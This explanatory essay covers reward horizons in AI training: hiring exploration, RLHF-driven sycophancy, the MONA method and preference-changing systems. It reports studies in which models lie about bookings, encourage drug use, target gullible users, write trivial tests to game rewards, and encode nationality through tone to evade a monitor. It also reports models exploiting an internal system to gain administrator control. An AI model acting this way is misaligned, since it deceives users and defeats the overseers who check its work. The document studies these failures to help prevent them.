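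The paper's method predicts how rejected people would have done and pushes the system to accept some of the people it is unsure about, to improve its predictions. The paper tests it on simulated loans, bail decisions and school admissions, but not on hiring. In the loan simulation, methods that learned only from accepted people left gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points between the groups in the chance that a good borrower gets a loan. The new method cut the gap to 3 points. In the school simulation, no method reached the target of 5 points.

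Fairness substantially reduced profit in the loan simulation. Each system started with 1,000 units of money. The new method's recorded total was 1,246, against 1,625 for a system that only maximised profit, so it made about 60% less profit. This doesn't contradict Jabbari and Wang, who used a different standard of fairness and much more favourable assumptions, but it does show that a long horizon alone doesn't stop fairness from reducing profit.

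### Who pays for exploration

Exploration in hiring uses some people's applications to learn about others. The company pays for interviews that are less likely to lead to a hire, but an applicant can lose more. Someone rated 0.30 ± 0.02 can lose an interview to someone rated 0.25 ± 0.10 because the company already knows a lot about people similar to the first applicant. In Li and colleagues' data, Asian applicants were in this position most often. They made up 59% of the applicants and 57% of the people the recruiters interviewed, but only 43% of the exploring algorithm's choices. The company and future applicants benefit later, but the person who missed out does not.

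The applicants whom the company explores get an opportunity they would otherwise have missed, but they have to prepare for interviews that are less likely to succeed. These interviews can take real effort. The AI interview studied in *Better Together* (2025) lasted 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of the applicants invited to it finished. They also represent their group whether they want to or not, because the company will judge later applicants from that group partly by how the explored applicants do.

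These drawbacks don't make exploration wrong. Nobody has a right to an interview just because an algorithm's estimate of them is slightly higher, particularly when that estimate comes from a history of interviewing some groups less than others. A greedy rule also harms people, but they are harder to notice because they are good applicants the company never meets. The case for exploring is weaker if the company continues after it has learned what it needs to know, or if it uses the same unusual applicants for practice without ever hiring them.

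Medical researchers ask patients for consent before experimenting on them. Li and colleagues' algorithms only re-ranked old applications and affected nobody, so in that sense the researchers didn't need consent. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment did affect people's chances of a job. A university ethics committee approved it, the AI told applicants that it was an AI, and applicants knew that a human would make the decision. But Jabarian and Henkel call it a "natural field experiment", a term economists generally use for studies whose participants don't know they are in one.

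Many applicants may not know that an algorithm has assessed them. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an online experiment with about 1,900 people, 75% said that AI had evaluated them before and 13% weren't sure. Agreement is also weak consent when it is a condition of applying and the applicant needs the job.

When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that, compared with assigning an interviewer, offering this choice benefits employers and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones. An employer that wants consent without this effect could explain the exploration in advance, limit it to a fixed share of interviews, and let applicants ask for a human review.

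Discrimination law limits how an employer may explore. Li and colleagues describe two principles in US law, one against treating applicants differently because of their race or sex, and one against practices that lead to very different success rates between groups. The European Union has similar rules against direct and indirect discrimination. An algorithm that gives applicants a bonus because their race is rare in the data risks breaking the rule on different treatment. The greedy algorithm more than halves the share of interviews that go to Black and Hispanic applicants, so it is more exposed to a claim about unequal success rates.

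Hu and Chen's rule would be even harder to defend in the United States, because it needs a different threshold for each group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. Enforcement of the rule on outcomes has weakened since April 2025, when an executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The order didn't change the statute, so applicants can still sue employers themselves. In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 classes recruitment systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

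An American employer that wanted to explore would therefore probably have to hide race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm. In Li and colleagues' data, hiding them would have kept most of the improvement in hiring yield but only about a third of the increase in interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants.

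## Chat assistants: approval now against benefit later

Unlike employers, who can see how their hires turn out, a company that runs a chat assistant usually sees only the conversation. If someone asks whether to leave a partner or quit a job, the company may learn within seconds that the person liked the reply, but it rarely learns how the decision worked out.

### How ratings become a reward

A chat assistant starts as a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it to give replies that people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a score r. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

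chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. Once the reward model's scores fit the recorded choices, it scores new replies from the language model, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), developers now also use written principles and text generated by other models, but human feedback still plays a central role.

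Each rating covers one reply or one conversation, so nothing that happens to the user afterwards affects the reward. Raising the discount factor doesn't help, because later events aren't included in the sum of rewards. This hardly matters for a summary or a piece of code, which the rater can check on the spot. But people who rate advice have to predict how it will turn out.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem formally. The true value of advice, U, is the discounted sum of what the user gains and loses after the conversation. Users can't observe U when they rate the advice, so they rate what they expect:

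immediate rating = average U, according to what the user believes after the conversation

An assistant can raise the user's immediate approval rating by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic. Liang and colleagues found that training often led assistants to exaggerate benefits and leave out drawbacks.

Replies that are each harmless can also add up to harm. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth, and ratings of individual replies would not show this harm.

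### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual term for such excessive agreement and praise.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

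Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the honest reply wins when the thumbs signal's weight is below 0.5, and the flattering reply wins when it is above 0.5. A signal that is useful at a low weight can therefore reverse the ranking at a higher one. OpenAI does not give the real weights or compare the update with a version that leaves out the thumbs signal. It says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

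The company's tests before the release generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on this one, just as it would on the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the test results were positive.

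By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would be an improvement, but satisfaction is still a proxy for benefit. Someone who fell out with a friend after bad advice from the assistant might still be satisfied with it.

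### Training on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model learns mainly from user approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, played by language models, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated.

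| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again | Encourage the wish |
| Booking travel or tickets | Hearing that a booking had worked (they couldn't see the error messages) | Lie about the booking, or talk users out of making one |
| Advice on a risky choice | The conversation after they had made the choice and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers, so that more users would go ahead |
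| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with support for violence |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, the trained model told a chef who had survived an overdose that taking a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea.

Most people wouldn't reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a simulated population in which only 2% of users did. The model could see notes from earlier conversations, with clues about each user's character. It learned to give harmful advice to the 2% and behave well with the rest. In one test, two nearly identical users had shouted at their staff and families. The model encouraged the user described as independent to look for the causes of his stress, but told the one described as gullible that his staff and family were weak and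 to blame. This behavior earns the most reward because both kinds of user approve of the advice they get.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it made the model look safer. On one standard sycophancy test, its score fell to 0.06, compared with 0.14 before any of this training.

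The second remedy was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked reliably. The model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got past the filter. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from making them. After an error, for example, it told someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles at several films could be tiring. Users might never notice this, though they would soon discover a false booking.

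The simulated users were designed to give bad feedback, so these experiments show the effects of training on such feedback, not how common it is. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort people's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average, so a reward based on these ratings would favour them.

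### What agreement does to people in a conflict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*) that, on average, 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

| Type of message | Models endorsed the action | People endorsed the action |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 48% more than people | 39% |
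| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | 47% | not given |

The headline figure matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be a difference in percentage points. The 0% for Reddit comes from the researchers choosing only posts where readers had sided against the poster. Models still took the poster's side in about half of these cases.

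Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with either a sycophantic or a critical model. The table gives the live chat results on scales from 1 to 7.

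| Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic model |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Wish to use the model again | 13% higher |

The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined conflicts, where participants' belief that they were right rose by 62% and 43%. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% better across the experiments. Neither telling people that a reply came from an AI nor using a colder tone protected them from these effects.

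Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so some people who became more convinced they were right may have been right. The experiments also compared agreeing replies with critical ones, so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. They measured people's intentions right after a single conversation, and those intentions may fade before anyone has a chance to apologise.

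### Effects over several weeks

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model every other day for three weeks, or to use no model.

People who used the sycophantic model ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. The difference seems to come from comparing other people with the model, because they felt almost as well understood by it as by the people around them.

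But throughout the three weeks, they found the sycophantic model more helpful and felt better after talking to it. They also felt increasingly that it understood them. So collecting the same ratings for longer would not have revealed the problem. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three models without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial with 992 people. Talking to a model every day changed how close people felt to it and how useful they thought it was more than personalised replies did. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal issue with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but their well-being did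 not improve.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 Americans to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day before the study, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services.

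Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. This small effect would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as recipes and ideas for work. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Stopping had no significant effect on people's emotional state or wider well-being at either point.

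The estimate is uncertain for several reasons. Zhao and colleagues planned the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, but the effect they found was much smaller, so its true size is hard to estimate precisely. About 14% of the 14-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the other group. Only 81% of those who remained in the 14-day group fully followed the rules. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to do them good.

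Above all, the experiment tests the use of AI assistants, not the reward that developers train them on. Someone who gets a recipe from an assistant doesn't ask a parent for it, whether the assistant was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or on users' health ten years later. To test the reward, researchers would need to randomly assign people to assistants that differ only in what they were trained on and compare how those people fare. Ibrahim and colleagues' study comes closer because it varied how the model behaved, but they used instructions, not a different reward, to make the model sycophantic.

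### Ratings after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues did compare two rewards directly. Their remedy is to show raters the outcome before they rate the advice. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and bad advice could hurt people, so they simulate the outcomes instead:

1. The assistant advises a simulated customer, who decides whether to buy something.
2. Another language model works out whether the product meets the customer's needs.
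3. The rater learns this and then rates the assistant.

The simulator does not need to see the conversation, so the assistant gains nothing by describing things too favorably. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive even if the simulator makes mistakes. In training, language models played both the customers and the raters.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. One version was trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the assistant about features and prices. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest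 was $400 scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Right after the chat, people rated both assistants about equally, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference. But on average, customers of the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing.

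The method suits shopping because the outcome is a fact on a product sheet, which the simulator only has to reveal. If someone asks whether to break off a friendship, the simulator has to predict what would happen, perhaps with no information about the friend except the user's complaints. If it predicted that the break would go well, raters would be led to approve the same flattering advice as before. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

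### Rewarding whole conversations and later lives

Anderson and colleagues, in a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. They describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Signs in a single reply** that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging users to consider another person's point of view.
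- **Predictions of how a conversation will end**, made partway through by a model trained on earlier conversations. Developers could use these for potential-based shaping, as in sepsis treatment.
- **Comparisons of whole conversations**, preferring those that leave people with less regret or more clarity. Developers would have to collect these outcomes over time.

The paper also suggests asking volunteers how they are doing days or weeks later, at first only to evaluate models and then, if the answers prove reliable, to train them. Users could choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them, and they could always overrule it. Whether a system may ever override what a user wants now is a separate dispute. The paper argues for these rewards but doesn't test them.

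Rewarding a whole conversation doesn't help if the later ratings are also misleading. In Williams and colleagues' setting for advice on risky choices, the reward included ratings given after the user had acted, so training could reward the model for influencing the action. One simulated user with a transplanted organ asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine. The model encouraged it, and the user came back delighted, though the harm would have come long after the conversation ended.

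*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, simulates the same conflict over a longer period. A simulated person's loneliness drifts over time, and repeated short-term comfort causes hidden harm that accumulates. A system trained to maximise engagement learned to provide immediate relief without improving the person's underlying state. A reward for long-term well-being is meant to encourage that improvement. The researchers built the harm into the simulation, so the result does not show that comforting real people has this effect.

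A simpler version shows what the horizon does. Suppose a comforting reply makes someone feel 3 points better today but half a point worse on every later day. With a discount factor of γ per day, its total value is:

3 − 0.5 × γ / (1 − γ)

This is +1 at γ = 0.8 and −1.5 at γ = 0.9, so a system that gives more weight to future rewards would stop giving this kind of comfort. But that holds only if the reward measures how the person feels. If it measures time spent chatting, and lonelier people chat more, giving more weight to future rewards increases the system's incentive to keep them lonely.

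### Plenty of clicks, few outcomes

The main objection to long-term rewards is the practical one that data on long-term outcomes are scarce. Companies get ratings within seconds, in huge numbers and at almost no cost. Someone may have fifty conversations with an assistant in a month, but a survey at the end gives only one answer for all of them. The sepsis systems had one result for about a dozen decisions, while a chat assistant would have one for hundreds of replies.

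The outcomes are also private, and to use them a company would have to link what people said about their marriages or their health to how their lives went afterwards. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they mostly couldn't tell what people did next or whether they came to regret it. The outcomes are confounded too. Losing a job may make a person both feel worse and ask an assistant for more advice, which would make the advice look harmful. People who answer follow-up surveys may also differ from those who don't.

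Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and propose collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who consent. They also point out that engagement and immediate approval already affect people's lives in the long run, without anyone checking how.

As with mortality in sepsis treatment, long-term outcomes are easier to use for testing than for training. A company could randomly assign people to two versions of an assistant and survey them at the end of the trial. It would need about 1,600 responses per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness. That would be a large study for a university, but it is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The company could keep training on easily collected ratings and use the survey to decide which version to release.

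This would also keep the survey more reliable as a proxy, because training on the answers would reward any reply that raised them, including one that merely persuaded people that their lives were going well.

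## Training with a short horizon on purpose: the MONA experiments

If a company did train its assistant on a survey of users' well-being three months later, the assistant could earn a high reward by giving good advice for three months. It could also use hundreds of replies that each look harmless to slowly lower users' expectations, or to nudge the unhappiest ones to leave before the survey. A longer horizon lets a system combine more steps, and people may not understand what the steps are for.

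*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. Such a hack takes at least two steps, none of which would earn the high reward alone, whereas an assistant that flatters a user can hack its reward in one step. The early steps can also weaken the checks on later ones, or lead to situations that nobody has seen before.

Learning systems sometimes find strategies that experts can't follow. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Go has a clear winner, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. When the reward is only a proxy, a baffling strategy with a high score may be good or may exploit a fault in the proxy, and people may be unable to tell which.

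Developers usually correct the reward when they find reward hacking, which leaves undetected hacks in place. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed removing the incentive for multi-step hacks instead. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains a system to look only one step ahead, while an overseer judges how promising each step is for the future.

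### Where the foresight comes from

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum of rewards:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

MONA keeps the first reward and replaces the rest with an approval score A:

R₁ + A

The overseer, which can be a person or another model, estimates how much a step improves the chances of later success, without seeing what follows from it. The training signal for that step excludes later rewards, as if the discount factor γ were zero.

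In ordinary training, a high reward at step five also reinforces the steps that led up to it, whether or not anyone understands why they helped. Under MONA, it reinforces only step five. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look promising to the overseer. The Oralytics designers did something similar when they replaced the delayed harm of a prompt with a penalty guessed by experts.

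If the overseer is perfect, so that A equals the total later reward under the best possible policy, then R₁ + A is the same quantity that ordinary training maximises, and both MONA and ordinary training arrive at the best policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if A instead measures how well some expert would do from the next state on, the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the expert, assuming perfect optimisation.

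### A two-step example

Suppose a system writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer rates the tests from 0 to 1, and the reward for the program is the share of those tests it passes.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's rating of the tests | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Share of tests the program passes | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total in ordinary training (γ = 1) | 1.5 | 1.7 |
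| Score for the first step under MONA | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Share of real cases the program handles | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training picks the trivial tests, because the easy second step more than makes up for the lower rating. MONA compares only the ratings, 0.9 and 0.7, so it picks the thorough tests. At the second step, it rewards the program for passing them.

The designers could also prevent the hack in ordinary training by setting γ below 0.5 or by making the rating count more than twice as much. But to find those thresholds, they would have to know how much reward the hack earns. MONA works as long as the overseer rates the trivial tests slightly lower, even without realising what they are for. If the overseer rated both sets of tests equally, MONA training would not favour either.

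### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA on three tasks. In the first two, which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

| Task | Undesired strategy | Observed reward | True target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Write trivial tests, then a program that passes only those | Ordinary training higher | MONA higher |
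| Deciding on loans | Hint at nationality through the tone of a summary | Ordinary above 0.4, MONA about 0.4 | Only the ordinary system's decisions depended on nationality |
| Pushing a box into a hole | Block a camera, then score twice | Ordinary about 1.9, MONA about 1.0 | Ordinary about 0.1, MONA about 1.0 |

**Writing code.** The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, and the solution earned reward for passing them. The true goal was to score well on separate, high-quality tests that the model never saw. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary system had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. It then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The paper plots the scores without stating final figures, but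 the pattern held across ten runs of each method.

Ten copies of a trivial test are all valid and correct, so it isn't obvious why the model trained with MONA avoided them. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, raised this with Lindner, one of the MONA researchers. Lindner thought the rating model probably favoured thorough tests somewhat, although its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. The team never tried a rater that checked only correctness. The result is therefore stronger evidence for MONA when overseers slightly prefer the better step than when they can't tell the difference.

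**Deciding on loans.** The model had to summarise an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the most a system could average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

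The ordinary system beat that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same.

In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary system still hid nationality, so the penalty can't be the main cause of the concealment. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model tended to avoid the subject before this training.

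**Pushing a box.** On a small grid, a system had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point of observed reward, so the system could earn 2 by blocking the camera with one box, pushing in the other, and then pushing in the first. Under the true target, the second box cancelled the point for the first, so this hack scored 0. Both scores leave out a small penalty for each move.

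*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data the original team released for its neural-network version. The ordinary system hacked in 91.5% of runs and did the task properly in 7.7%. MONA did it properly in 99.9% and never hacked. The averages in the table follow from these rates and leave out the penalty for moves.

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with a system that always hacked, to test whether MONA had avoided the hack only because the system never came across it. The system unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour.

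They also varied the horizon from one step to fifty in a simpler version of the task. Longer horizons made hacking more common. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, the system needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but Lindner says that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked without hacking. Random errors are a mild test, though, because an overseer who consistently favoured the first step of a hack would be much more dangerous.

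### Why the overseer must not look at the results

The hack can return when the overseer's approval depends on how a step turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and basing approval on the decision that copy made. The system learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed model, even though training optimized only one step ahead.

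A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders might notice that a summary hints at nationality, correctly expect it to score highly, and bid up its price. An overseer who relied on the price would approve the hack without understanding it.

This advice conflicts with the remedy that Liang and colleagues proposed for chat assistants, which was to show raters a simulated outcome before they rate the assistant's advice. Seeing the outcome protects raters from advice that sounds better than it is, but exposes them to plans whose results look better than they are. Showing the outcome was fairly safe in their shopping task because the assistant couldn't change the product. An assistant that advises someone for months can influence both the outcome and how the person describes it.

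An overseer who only imagines an action's future consequences can still be misled. Filan takes up an argument the researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020. Suppose a system is writing a book, and its first paragraph leads the overseer to imagine a finished book that sells well. If the overseer doesn't realise that the book will also be propaganda for AI, the overseer's approval rewards the first step towards writing that propaganda.

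Filan concludes that MONA is safe if the overseer either doesn't foresee the high reward or foresees it and sees what is wrong with it. The danger is that the overseer foresees the good result but not the bad route to it. For example, someone may correctly predict that a new company will make a profit without knowing that it will do so by fraud. Lindner accepts that this can happen but expects it to be rare when a person thinks a plan through. The paper doesn't prove that it is rare, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't guarantee protection against multi-step hacks.

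### What MONA costs

MONA keeps a system from learning strategies that the overseer can't understand, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a system trained this way could have learned AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol. Filan is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves, so a system could surpass its overseer by a fair margin. Filan suggests measuring that margin by training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur.

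The designers also have to decide how long a step is, which could be one click or a day's work. A system that works for a day between ratings can complete a hack within one step. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the system couldn't do irreparable harm. For a research assistant, this might mean rating its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

Lindner points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, as used to train chat assistants, is already close to MONA because it usually rates one reply at a time. This short horizon does not prevent flattery, which earns a higher rating for the reply that contains it.

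Good approval is expensive if people have to supply it, so Heath tried training simple statistical models to supply it in the box-pushing task. In the best run, the system never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that a system that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath's overseer also learned partly from examples of hacking, so somebody had to be able to recognise the hack, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

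There is little evidence from realistic tasks. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction in which two systems could collude, but ordinary training never settled on collusion, so MONA had nothing to prevent. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and correct.

That advice looks less secure now. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that hacks have become more sophisticated and often take more steps, and that no known remedy is robust to rapidly improving systems. In one case, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. The company noticed only when the system crashed. MONA is designed to prevent plans like these, but its success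 on two-step tasks and a small grid is weak evidence that it would have stopped them.

### Caring about the long term without optimising over it

MONA separates two things that a long horizon usually combines, and a system can have either without the other. One is long-term concern, where the reward for a step reflects its later effects. The other is long-term optimisation, where training searches for sequences of steps with the highest total reward.

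| | Reward reflects immediate results | Reward reflects later effects |
|---|---|---|
| Training looks one step ahead | A bandit that maximises the next click | MONA; the toothbrushing app with its penalty |
| Training looks many steps ahead | A recommender that maximises a year of clicks | A sepsis system that earns reward for survival |

Lengthening the recommender's horizon further would only add to its incentive to change people's tastes.

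MONA trains an agent to look only one step ahead, and it also requires the reward to come from someone's judgement of an action before its results are known. Without that second requirement, a bandit could look only one step ahead and still learn from a survey taken a year later. Training would then strengthen whatever raised the survey score, by whatever route.

That restriction is a drawback when the overseer's judgement is wrong. An overseer who shared doctors' beliefs before the heart-rhythm drug trial would have approved every dose, and only the deaths revealed the mistake. Under MONA, overseers could still learn from such a trial and judge later treatments differently, as long as the system's reward doesn't depend directly on each patient's survival.

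## When the system changes what people want: whose judgement counts

When a reward is based on human judgement, the person judging can change, whether they are a chat assistant's user or the overseer in MONA training. Over a long horizon, a system may earn more reward by changing that person than by doing better work.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. The case gets worse if its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, because it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied,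 though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the outside world, A is the set of actions, and Θ (theta) is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The rule T gives the probabilities of the next world state and cognitive state, both of which an action can change.

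In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. The two Bobs judge these actions differently:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system makes one choice a day and is scored each day by Bob as he is that day. Over H days, doing nothing scores 10H. Showing conspiracies every day scores −100 on the first day and 100 on each later day, for a total of 100(H − 1) − 100. Doing nothing scores higher over two days (20 against 0), but showing conspiracies scores higher over three (100 against 30). If the days never end and the designers use a discount factor γ instead, showing conspiracies scores higher once γ exceeds 0.55, which is an effective horizon of just over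 two days.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the changed person would give higher average rewards than the system could ever get from the original person, the change is always worthwhile for the system over a long enough horizon.

A short horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so only a longer horizon discourages it. It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. A video recommender may choose one video at a time by predicting how long the whole visit will last. Carroll and colleagues show that if its developers keep retraining it on the results, and its predictions are accurate, it ends up with the same policy as full reinforcement learning.

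### Eight ways to choose the judge

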